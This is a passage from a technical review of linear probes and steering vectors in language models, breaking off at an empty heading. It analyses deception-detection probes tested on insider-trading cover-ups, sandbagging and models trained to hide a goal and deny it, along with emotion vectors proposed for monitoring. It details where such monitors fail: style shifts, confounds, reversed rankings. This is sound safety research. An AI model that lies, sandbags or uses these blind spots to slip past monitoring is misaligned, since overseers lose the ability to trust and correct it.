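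The search could succeed even if role-play and the target had no concept in common. Suppose each of the 100 components separates honest from deceptive responses by 0.6 standard deviations in both datasets, with independent noise. In the target, however, a coin toss for each component decides whether deceptive responses lie higher or lower than honest ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on role-play would then be at chance on the target on average. But about 50 components would point the same way in both datasets, and a probe that used only 12 of those would have an AUROC of 0.93.

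The components the search chose give some reason to take this possibility seriously. When the search used all of each target's labels, the sets for report and confirm shared no components, although both come from the same trading scenario. Five components appeared in more than one of the three sets, while random sets of those sizes would share between three and four. Different components can sometimes serve the same function, so the small overlap doesn't rule out a common concept. But the search is much better evidence that the role-play probe has poor weights than that the model has one compact subspace for deception.

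### Why the probe's own weights are no guide

Yoo and Skapars also tested a way to choose components without target labels. They ranked the components by their absolute weight in the role-play probe times their standard deviation, then trained a new probe on the top ones. It transferred about as well as the original. Only two of the 15 highest-ranked components appear in any of the three sets that the search chose.

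This is the non-identifiability problem again, because a confound that predicts the label in the role-play data gets a large weight, just as the concept does.

Ranking components by the weights of a probe trained on the target did well on the report set but fell below chance on sandbagging. The final probe still took its weights from role-play, where a component that separates sandbagging well can point the opposite way. So a component has to be informative in both datasets and also point the same way in both, as in the example with coin tosses.

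### Letting a language model choose

Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components by their meaning. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Its instructions were to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrases. They ran the rating twice. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 both times.

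| Probe | Insider trading, report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the report set, this scored 0.881, compared with 0.706 for the original probe and 0.929 for the search, so it closed 78% of the gap between them. On sandbagging, it closed 25% of the gap. On the confirm set, nearly every method did about equally well, so the comparison is not very informative.

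This result is more useful than the search because the components were chosen without target data. The 19 components also did better than either the 19 with the most variance or the remaining 81. A comparison with random sets of 19 would have shown how much of the gain comes from using fewer components.

The descriptions suggest why the gain was so uneven. Two components contrast denying or deflecting with giving details, and the search chose both of them for the report set and for sandbagging. In the report set, a deceptive response hides what the model did, so a detector of denials should work well. A sandbagging response is just a bad answer, so there is nothing to deny. If this explanation is right, the 19 components partly detect denial and deflection, which are common tactics of liars, and the probe would also flag honest denials. GPT-5-mini's output included the caveat that truthful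 speakers deny things too. The explanation could be tested on trading logs in which Alpha used no inside information and truthfully denied using it.

These results come from one layer of one model and one source dataset. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the chosen components while the model ran, so the results don't show whether the model uses them when it lies.

### The instruction pair

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built instruction-pair probes like those in the previous section. Natarajan and colleagues report that those probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same prompts on Gemma 2 9B, the AUROC on sandbagging was only 0.518. The two studies used different models and test responses, so the prompts alone don't determine the result.

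The 70.6% of variance that Natarajan and colleagues attribute to the instruction pair comes from an analysis of variance over four construction choices. If $y_i$ is the score of probe $i$, $\bar y$ the overall average, and $\bar y_g$ the average of the $n_g$ probes that share option $g$ of some factor, the factor's share of the variance is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g\,(\bar y_g - \bar y)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

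They later repeated the analysis on a larger model, with very similar results.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely each factor varies. Suppose one instruction pair gives AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.64 at two layers and another gives 0.80 and 0.84. The pair then accounts for 96% of the variance and the layer for 4%. If the second pair gave 0.64 and 0.68 instead, each factor would account for half, although changing the layer still changes AUROC by 0.04. The instruction pairs in the study ranged from white lies to forged evidence, but the researchers compared only three layers of Gemma.

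Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive and not the content of a statement. But the way the training data was built makes the small share for content almost inevitable. Each statement appears after both prompts, so any feature of the statement is equally common in the two classes and cancels out in the difference of means. The resulting direction reflects all the differences in how the two prompts affect the activations, and intention is only one candidate, as it was for Kumar's probes.

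### Changes of style

Kumar also tested whether these probes still work when the model's writing style changes. Kumar prompted Gemma 3 models to answer honestly or give a false answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate, a five-year-old child or a robot. Probes trained on plain answers had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on plain answers. Their average AUROC over the eight styles was 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite the accidental cues that the probes had learned.

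Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data improved performance on the other four. At 4 billion parameters, the AUROC on the unseen styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979. For the largest model, Kumar contrasts the collapse to 0.485 with 0.983 after the augmentation, and concludes that the decline with size came entirely from narrow training data. However, the two figures come from different layers:

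| Gemma 3 27B probe | Layer | AUROC on four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers only | 34 | 0.921 |
| Four styles added | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Kumar reselected the layer during the augmented training, so the styled data may have helped to find it, but a probe trained without styled answers already performed well at that layer. The like-for-like gain from augmentation is 0.062, which is still a clear improvement, and it occurred on styles absent from the probe's training data.

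Every styled test kept the instruction to be honest or to lie, so style augmentation can't remove the confound between lying and being told to lie. Removing it requires training data with lies that nobody asked for. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, collected such lies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt stated a fact and described a situation, and the user asked about the fact. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, to leave something out or to make something up, and this instruction determined the label. In the spontaneous set, the situation only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another model labelled its response.

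| Training data | AUROC on instructed lies | AUROC on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

A probe trained on spontaneous lies lost almost no AUROC when tested on instructed ones, but a probe trained on instructed lies lost 0.063 on spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels make the probe less likely to rely on features of one setting. A simpler explanation is that the spontaneous data contain no instruction to lie, so a probe trained on them has to use other features. A probe trained on the instructed data can do well on those data by detecting the instruction, but that cue is missing from the spontaneous data. Its AUROC of 0.918 on the spontaneous data shows that it had learned more than the instruction. The directions for made-up answers in the two settings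 also had a cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions.

### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe built from the default pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, scored 0.032 higher than the default. Choosing the best of the 16 types for each dataset gave an average 0.108 higher than the default.

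A probe specialised for overt lies did better than the default probe in one case, where the model plays a spokesperson for an aircraft manufacturer and is asked about a known safety problem. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while the specialised probe classified it as honest. The researchers suspect that the default probe classifies honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, much like the probes that track compliance.

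The gain of 0.108 is probably too high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset using the same data they scored it on. One dataset has only 54 examples, and with so few, chance alone typically moves an AUROC by about 0.07. Chance does not fully explain which probe is best, though. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, against 6% for a random choice. Choosing a probe this way still requires labelled examples from the target, as the search by Yoo and Skapars does.

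For a test without such labels, they generated new data for each type. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about three expected by chance. But a model had been told to produce each type of deception, so a probe could succeed by matching one instruction to a similar one. Luikham's results suggest that this success may not carry over to spontaneous lies. Classifiers trained to distinguish made-up answers, omissions and honest answers in instructed responses recognised only 16% of spontaneous made-up answers and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

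A model may also distinguish fewer than 16 types of deception. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were highly correlated, and the 16 probes fell into four groups. Specialisation might therefore require only a few probes.

Stronger evidence for using several probes is that a probe's ranking can reverse on new data, so that it tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Kumar trained a probe on a separate set of 1,000 role-play scenarios and tested it on answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. Its AUROC was 0.854 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.222 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found a similar reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14 on a dataset in which the model denied having dangerous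 knowledge, although probes trained on that dataset reached about 0.95. They also trained probes on made-up answers, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture, and the mixture was not the best choice on any of four test sets. They propose specialised probes and a mechanism that selects among them.

This result has two caveats. Cooney and colleagues report errors in the labels of the benchmark's harm-related scenarios, including the one where the reversal occurred. Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 examples from the collection of lies, which may be too few for a mixture to help.

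The failed transfers are evidence against a universal deception probe, but Kumar's other argument against one rests on a misunderstanding. Kumar concludes that no single direction can capture deception because a probe restricted to the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. The ordinary linear probe in the same study also uses a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The weaker result shows only that the useful direction is not the one with the most variance.

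A single probe is useful because a monitor needs to detect deception without knowing its type in advance. The joint probe that Ying and colleagues trained worked on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging as well as on plain statements. It may be only a sum of detectors, but that is good enough for monitoring the types it includes. The modest gain of 0.032 in Natarajan and colleagues' study doesn't contradict this, because they trained their single probe on one instruction pair rather than on all the pairs together.

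Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took broad training furthest, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Many end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer can be true or false, and the reply can be "yes" or "no", which gives four combinations:

| First answer | Reply "yes" | Reply "no" |
|---|---|---|
| True | honest | deceptive |
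| False | deceptive | honest |

If all four cases are equally common, neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label on its own, so the probe has to use something that depends on both. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length.

As the training data grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, the probes kept improving on agents that secretly pursued a second task. But every smaller sample contained all 28 families, so this comparison measures the effect of more data, not more families. Training on 5, 10 and 28 families with the same total number of transcripts would measure the effect of more families.

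The broad training also worked on lies that a reader could not identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of a Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of the model's own goal from true denials of other goals with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.997. But a much simpler method, measuring how strongly the model favoured an admission over a denial after the follow-up question, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from asking the follow-up question.

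Calling each of these detectors "one probe" is also a loose use of the term. The most flexible is a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens, so it could contain several specialised detectors and learn when to use each. It had little advantage over averaged linear probes on most of the larger models, but on Kimi K3 it scored 0.98 at detecting secret tasks, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes.

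Running separate probes side by side raises the total rate of false alarms, which the average AUROCs don't show. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest responses and their errors are independent, together they flag about 15%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, and would then miss more lies. The total would rise less if the probes' errors were correlated, but that would also mean the probes are less specialised. A fair comparison would require training one joint probe and a set of specialised ones on the same examples, setting both to the same total false-alarm rate, and testing them on a type of deception missing from the training data.

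## Emotion directions extracted from different sources

Because there are many related emotions, researchers can contrast each one with all the others instead of with a single opposite. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes such directions for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls them emotion vectors and suggests monitoring them while a model works, because a spike in the "desperate" vector might give early warning of misbehaviour. The vectors come from short stories, but a monitor would have to apply them to code, emails and chats.

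### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories or code. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, lists the settings they disclosed and reuses them on Google's Gemma 2 27B. The original method has four steps.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. Each story must convey its emotion without naming it.
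2. The model processes the stories. The researchers take a layer about two-thirds of the way through and average each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They average over the stories for each emotion $e$ to get $\mu_e$, then subtract the average over all the emotions. This is called centring.
4. They run emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and compute the principal components of those activations. They keep as many of the top components as it takes to explain half of the variance, and delete them from every emotion vector.

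If the columns of $U$ are the neutral components, the vector for emotion $e$ is

$$d_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_k \mu_k, \qquad v_e = d_e - U U^\top d_e$$

Centring cancels whatever is equally common in the stories about every emotion, including the story format, Claude's general style, and the topics, since each topic occurs equally often with every emotion. It can't remove a habit specific to one emotion. If Claude sets frightening stories at night more often than other stories, the "afraid" vector will contain a component for night.

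Centring also removes anything the emotions on the list have in common. If the list contained only fear, anger, sadness and disgust, centring would remove their shared unpleasantness, and the "afraid" vector would distinguish fear only from other unpleasant emotions. The list of 171 mixes pleasant with unpleasant states and calm with excited ones, so centring preserves those differences.

The neutral projection needs no labels for the confounds, unlike the oracle in the planted-topic experiment. It removes whatever varies most among the neutral dialogues, perhaps their subject or length, even if centring missed it. But it leaves in any confound that seldom varies in neutral text, such as exclamation marks. It also removes part of an emotion if neutral dialogues differ along the same direction, for example in friendliness. In Gemma, the projection removed 18% of the vectors' variance, but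 that figure doesn't show how much of that variance was unwanted.

### Tests on other documents

Anthropic ran the emotion vectors over a large collection of other documents and found that each one scored highest on passages clearly linked to its emotion. This shows that the vectors also detect emotions outside the stories. It is weaker evidence that each vector responds only to its own emotion, because a vector could score highest on those passages and still score fairly high on many unrelated ones.

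Hollowell examined the peaks more closely, using 47,274 documents from the same public sources. At least 52% of Gemma's vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Some of this may be harmless, because an activation can summarise the words before it, and earlier work found that models do this for sentiment at punctuation marks. But a peak in a passage about grief doesn't show that grief produced it.

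Much of the structure among the vectors is already present in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. An embedding depends only on its token, so this structure can come from word choice alone. Hollowell compared the main axis of the 171 vectors with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and found a correlation of 0.48 for the embeddings and 0.72 at the layer used for the vectors. For arousal (how activated a person is), the correlation with the second axis rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so arousal depends much more than valence on what the model computes from the words.

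Anthropic also ran a better test, using prompts that differ only in a number. In one set, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" score just before the reply increased and the "calm" score fell. Emotional vocabulary can't explain this, since it was the same in every prompt. A vector that only tracked large numbers could produce the same result, so the test is most convincing alongside prompts in which a larger number is good news.

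### Stories by other authors

Gemma's vectors closely resembled those reported for Claude, but Claude wrote the stories used for both, so some of the resemblance may come from the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) varied which model wrote the stories. Two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote nine stories per emotion and then processed both sets.

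The main axis correlated with human valence ratings in all four combinations of story writer and model, with peaks between 0.72 and 0.83. The correlation for arousal depended on which model wrote the stories. With Apertus's stories, it never exceeded 0.21 in either model, while with Gemma's stories it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they did not analyse the texts.

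### Stories compared with faces

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of sources. They built vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that process text and images. Their seven sources were stories by three different models, two collections of photographed faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), generated portraits, and generated scenes. They applied centring and the neutral projection to each source separately, then measured the cosine between vectors from different sources for the same emotion in the same model.

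| Sources compared | Average cosine over the six emotions |
|---|---|
| Two sets of stories | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Two sets of images | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Stories and images | 0.15 to 0.31 |

To interpret these cosines, suppose each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a part $c$ common to both sources and a part specific to its own source, with all these parts perpendicular. The cosine is then $\lVert c \rVert^2$, so two sets of stories share 60% to 71% of their squared length, while stories and images share only 15% to 31%. The common part may still include a confound, since all three story sets came from similar prompts. Some of what differs between sources may also be a legitimate sign of the emotion, since a face shows fear through wide eyes and a story shows it through what happens.

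Emotion vectors from different sources can have nearly the same effect even when their cosine similarity is low. Xing and colleagues added vectors to Qwen3-VL's activations while it processed AffectNet faces. Vectors extracted from stories raised the log-probability of the matching emotion word by 4.77 on average, compared with 4.96 for vectors extracted from AffectNet, although the cosine similarity between the two kinds was 0.25. The component they share could account for both effects.

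If so, averaging over sources should favour the common part, as in the earlier example with ten domains. The common part would make up 70% of the squared length of an average over seven sources if it made up 25% in each source. Xing and colleagues rotated three models' activations into a shared coordinate system, then averaged over the models and all seven sources to get one consensus vector per emotion. They split each of Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into a part inside the space spanned by the differences among the consensus vectors and a part outside it. At equal length, the inside part raised the matching word's log-probability by 5.39 and the outside part by 1.00.

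That is good evidence that most of the effect comes from what the sources share. But AffectNet was one of the seven sources, so a consensus built from the other six would be a cleaner test.

Averaging can also hide a source that disagrees with the rest. The RAF-DB vectors place disgust near happiness and fear near anger, whereas the other sources more often place disgust near anger and fear near surprise. Of the 50 RAF-DB test images closest to Qwen3-VL's RAF-DB disgust vector, 8% showed disgust, 46% happiness and 44% a neutral face. Disgust makes up 5% of the collection, so the vector found it only slightly more often than random selection would. By comparison, 80% of the AffectNet images closest to the AffectNet disgust vector showed disgust.

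Centring might explain why neutral faces score high on the disgust vector. If disgusted faces in RAF-DB are less expressive than the other emotional faces, centring would make the vector point partly towards weak expression. The vector still does well at separating disgust from the other five emotions, which is the comparison it was built for. When Xing and colleagues assigned each image to whichever of the six emotions scored highest after centring, they identified 60% of the disgusted faces.

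Classifiers built from RAF-DB transferred partly to AffectNet. They were right on 38% to 42% of AffectNet images, compared with 17% for guessing. Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors were right 51% of the time, so the RAF-DB classifiers kept roughly two-thirds of the improvement over guessing. They were less accurate than average on disgust and fear, the two emotions that RAF-DB places differently.

Xing and colleagues also deleted the span of the six emotion vectors, which has five dimensions because the centred vectors sum to zero. On images that Qwen3-VL had mostly classified correctly, accuracy fell from 0.993 to 0.814 for RAF-DB and from 0.986 to 0.781 for AffectNet. Deleting one emotion's vector lowered accuracy to 0.946 and 0.902, respectively, while deleting five random dimensions left it at 0.988 and 0.990.

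The model therefore seems to use these directions, though it kept most of its ability without them. Some of the remaining ability may come from the question's tokens, which had already received information about the image in earlier layers. The random control matched the number of dimensions but not the size of the change to the activations, which can matter a great deal.

### Labelled comments and the size of a change

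Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used text written by people instead of the stories. They built eight emotion directions in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, from 7,417 online comments in GoEmotions, which people had labelled by emotion. For each emotion, they subtracted the average of the other seven, which gives a vector in the same direction as centring but 8/7 as long.

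The neutral projection, built from 12,810 neutral comments, raised the mean AUROC on held-out comments from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. At the selected layers, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance among neutral comments, so the rule of removing half the variance removed only that component.

An improvement this large can occur without a confound. Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first encodes an emotion with noise of standard deviation 1, and the second varies between texts with a standard deviation of 20. If the class means differ by (2, 1), the direction (2, 1) has an AUROC of only 0.57, because its scores mostly reflect the second coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (2, 0), which has an AUROC of 0.92. Khan and colleagues' projection may have helped mainly by removing this kind of noise.

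The projection did not consistently help trained probes. In the small model, a logistic probe that used the eight emotion scores to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative was right 88.7% of the time with the original directions and 88.0% with the projected ones. In the larger model, the figures were 90.7% and 90.1%. This fits the noise explanation, because a trained probe can weight the eight scores so that any fluctuation they share cancels out. The projection matters more when someone reads a single vector's score directly, as a monitor for desperation would.

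Khan and colleagues also built a valence direction by subtracting the average of the four negative emotion directions from the average of the four positive ones. In the small model, its cosine with a direction from labelled tweets rose from 0.076 to 0.717 after the projection. They then added the original and projected versions to the activations and compared their effects with those of 50 random directions of the same length. The projected version had a larger effect than every random direction in all settings, while the original never had a larger effect than the strongest random direction.

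Their deletion experiment shows how much the size of a change can matter. Deleting the seven-dimensional space of the original emotion directions lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the small model and 9.7 in the larger one. Deleting seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points. But the random deletion removed far less of the activations' squared length than the emotion deletion did, 0.8% versus 4.7% in the small model and 0.4% versus 8.1% in the larger one.

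When Khan and colleagues scaled the emotion deletion down to the size of the random one, it still lowered scores by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than the random deletion in the two models. On sentences from film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. So the size of the change may also explain some of the contrast with random dimensions in Xing and colleagues' experiment.

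### Sentiment across two centuries

Directions for positive versus negative sentiment transfer between sources much better than directions for single emotions do. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means directions in a multilingual model that turns each sentence into one vector. They used three collections of sentences that people had rated for valence. Fiction4 contains English and Danish literature from 1798 to 1965, including hymns, fairy tales and poems. EmoBank mixes letters, blogs, news, essays, fiction and travel guides from 1990 to 2008, and the third collection consists of Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013. Positive examples were sentences rated at least one standard deviation above their collection's average, and negative examples were rated at least one standard deviation below it.

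The table gives the rank correlation between a direction's scores and the human ratings.

| Direction built from | Tested on Fiction4 | Tested on EmoBank | Tested on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| EmoBank | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

A direction from another collection lost at most 0.04, so style, period and genre can't contribute much to the scores. Two features of the study made transfer between collections easier. The embedding model was trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so it may discard much of the style before anyone builds a direction. Two of the collections also mix several genres, which keeps any one style from correlating with the label. The study covered only English and Danish, which are closely related.

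Within a single collection, the correlation for arousal was 0.67 on Facebook but only 0.42 on EmoBank. The correlation for dominance, the feeling of being in control, was 0.37 on EmoBank. EmoBank's human raters agreed less about arousal and dominance than about valence, so noisy ratings may partly explain the low correlations.

Neutral sentences lay off to one side of the line between negative and positive ones, so the cloud of points was curved. Neutral text therefore has features of its own, and a direction from neutral to positive text includes some of them. Subtracting neutral examples, a common way to build emotion directions, adds the same extra component to each direction.

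### When the shared part belongs to the concept

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built emotion directions in Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. For each of angry, happy, sad and surprised speech, Kuli averaged the activations over 800 recordings by ten speakers and subtracted the average for neutral recordings. Steering with these directions often produced the wrong emotion. When Kuli steered speech towards surprise, an automatic classifier gave it an average probability of 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happiness.

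To find what the four directions had in common, Kuli scaled each to length 1, stacked them in a matrix and took its first singular vector $s$, the line that captures the most of their combined squared length. This vector captured 61% to 64% of that total, compared with 25% if the four had been perpendicular. At one of the layers used for steering, its absolute cosine was 0.89 to 0.94 with the directions for angry, happy and surprised speech, but only 0.245 with the one for sad speech. The vector may largely encode arousal, which is high in the first three emotions.

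Kuli then kept a fraction $\beta$ of each direction's component along $s$:

$$v(\beta) = v - (1-\beta)\,(v \cdot s)\,s$$

The table shows the average probability that the classifier gave to the requested emotion, over 240 sentences per setting.

| Shared component kept | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
| Half | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
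| A quarter | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| None | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |

Removing the whole component made the directions for anger and surprise almost useless for steering, and weakened the one for happiness. The sadness direction hardly depended on the component, so removing it had little effect. Removing half of it improved steering towards anger, and the classifier's probability for happiness in the speech steered towards anger fell from 0.334 to 0.162. An anger score of 0.288 is close to the model's apparent limit, since real angry recordings scored only 0.315 after Moshi reproduced them. No setting was best for all four emotions, so choosing how much to remove would require a score to tune on.

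The full deletion removes much of what makes speech sound angry and magnifies what is left. A direction with a cosine of 0.92 to $s$ has a remainder of length 0.39. Kuli rescaled every direction to the same length before adding it, so any noise in that remainder grew about 2.6 times.

The deletion also changed the cosine between the angry and happy directions from 0.69 to −0.56. This doesn't show that the model represents anger and happiness as opposites, because removing what three similar directions share is enough to make their cosines negative. If three vectors of equal length sum to zero, each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Centring has the same effect, with an average cosine of about $-1/(n-1)$ for $n$ concepts, which is −0.2 for six emotions and almost zero for 171.

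The same component can be a nuisance in one comparison and part of the concept in another. For example, suppose speech has two coordinates, arousal and valence, each with noise of variance 1. Neutral speech is centred at (0, 0), angry speech at (3, −1) and happy speech at (3, 1). The table gives the AUROC for recognising anger.

| Direction for anger | Angry against neutral | Angry against happy |
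|---|---|---|
| (3, −1), all arousal kept | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| (1.5, −1), half kept | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| (0, −1), none kept | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Arousal accounts for most of the difference between anger and neutral speech, but it doesn't help distinguish anger from happiness. Whether to remove it from an anger direction depends on which kinds of speech the direction is used to separate from anger. Steering towards anger requires both distinctions, because the speech has to sound emotional and specifically angry. That could explain why removing half of the arousal worked best.

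Part of the component that emotion directions share can come from the recordings rather than from emotion. Kuli rebuilt the directions from two separate groups of five speakers and compared them across groups. The cosines between different emotions fell by about a third, so part of the original similarity came from using the same voices. The remaining similarity was still large. The angry direction from one group had a cosine of 0.65 with the other group's angry direction and 0.60 with its surprised direction.

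The neutral projection partially checks whether a component is specific to emotion, because a component that varies widely in neutral material can't be. But neutral speech also varies in energy, so the projection could remove arousal, which is needed to detect anger. A more direct check is to remove the component and test the probe on the distinction it will be used to make. For the "desperate" vector, that distinction is between desperation and ordinary work, whereas centring contrasts desperation with 170 other emotions. Scoring the same agent transcripts with the centred vector and with one built against neutral text would show which vector is the better monitor.

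## Logical inference and what adding or deleting a direction shows

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, almost never recognises a contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked it whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. A sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". On one set of 16,384 pairs, the model nearly always answered "entailment", so it got 99.7% of the 11,427 entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

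Yuan and Vlachos then tried to repair this with a steering vector. They subtracted the model's average activation on failures from its average on successes at layer 13 of 16, scaled the result to length 1.5 and added it while the model wrote its answer. When they added it only on contradictions, the model got all of them right. The vector may have repaired the model's reasoning or only made it say "contradiction".

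### How the answer label gets into the vector

Suppose a share $s$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures are contradiction pairs. The model answers "contradiction" when it gets a contradiction right or an entailment wrong, so this answer makes up a share $s$ of the successes and $1-f$ of the failures. By the earlier formula for the difference of means, the answer label enters the vector with weight

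$$p - q = s - (1 - f) = s + f - 1$$

and the true class of the pair enters with weight $s - f$.

| Successes | Failures | Weight of the answer label | Weight of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contradictions | All contradictions | 1 | 0 |
| All entailments | All contradictions | 0 | −1 |
| Half of each | Half of each | 0 | 0 |

Yuan and Vlachos describe their examples in two different ways. In one passage, the successes are entailments and the failures are contradictions, as in the second row. In an appendix, both groups are contradictions, as in the first row. Llama got 100 of them right when the prompt included worked examples, and got the other 100 wrong. Only the first row explains why the vector makes the model answer "contradiction", because in the second row the model answers "entailment" in both groups and the vector points towards entailment pairs. The first row may also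 add a confound, if only the successes had worked examples in their prompts.

The late layer makes the label especially influential. Let $w_C$ and $w_E$ be the vectors that the model's last step uses to score the two answers, and let $\hat v$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1. Ignoring the three layers in between, steering with strength $\alpha$ raises the score of "contradiction" relative to "entailment" by

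$$\alpha\,\hat v \cdot (w_C - w_E)$$

This number is the same for every pair of sentences. If the model favours "entailment" by 2 points on every pair, a shift of 3 flips every answer. If it favours "entailment" by 1 point on contradictions and 4 points on entailments, a shift of 2.5 makes every answer correct. In both cases, the vector only moves the threshold between the two answers and adds no information about which pairs contradict.

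### Cross-rule transfer

Yuan and Vlachos propose a test called cross-rule transfer, which applies the vector to rules that the model already gets right.

1. Find rules on which the unsteered model is right at least 95% of the time.
2. Add the vector on every example of those rules.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count the errors that have the target label, here "contradiction".
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, classify the vector as a repair. If it falls and most errors have the target label, classify the vector as a label bias.

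Accuracy on 500 entailment pairs fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them, up from 2. Testing on unrelated tasks such as trivia would not have shown this, because "contradiction" isn't a possible answer there.

The result rules out a clean repair, but it doesn't show that the vector destroyed an ability. A model that always answers "entailment" gets every entailment item right without using logic, so 99.6% accuracy on those items is weak evidence of competence. A better test would use rules for which both answers occur and the model gets both right.

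The steered model's answers also still depended on the pair. It answered "contradiction" to all contradictions but only 60% of entailments, so weaker steering might separate the two better. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores accuracy on contradictions without reducing it on entailments, but their table lists 100% accuracy at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and 68.3% at 1.5. If these figures cover both classes, as the unsteered 69.6% in the same table suggests, the model could already tell the two classes apart and mainly needed a different threshold, so a label bias would be a reasonable fix.

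Two further experiments support the label explanation. Adding the vector only at the final answer word gave the full improvement, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning gave none. This is strong evidence that the vector bypasses the reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos also added a constant to the target label's score, and accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks was identical to accuracy with the steering vector. This is weaker evidence, because steering made Llama answer "contradiction" to every question on those benchmarks, and any two interventions that force the same answer have the same accuracy.

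### Three untested repairs

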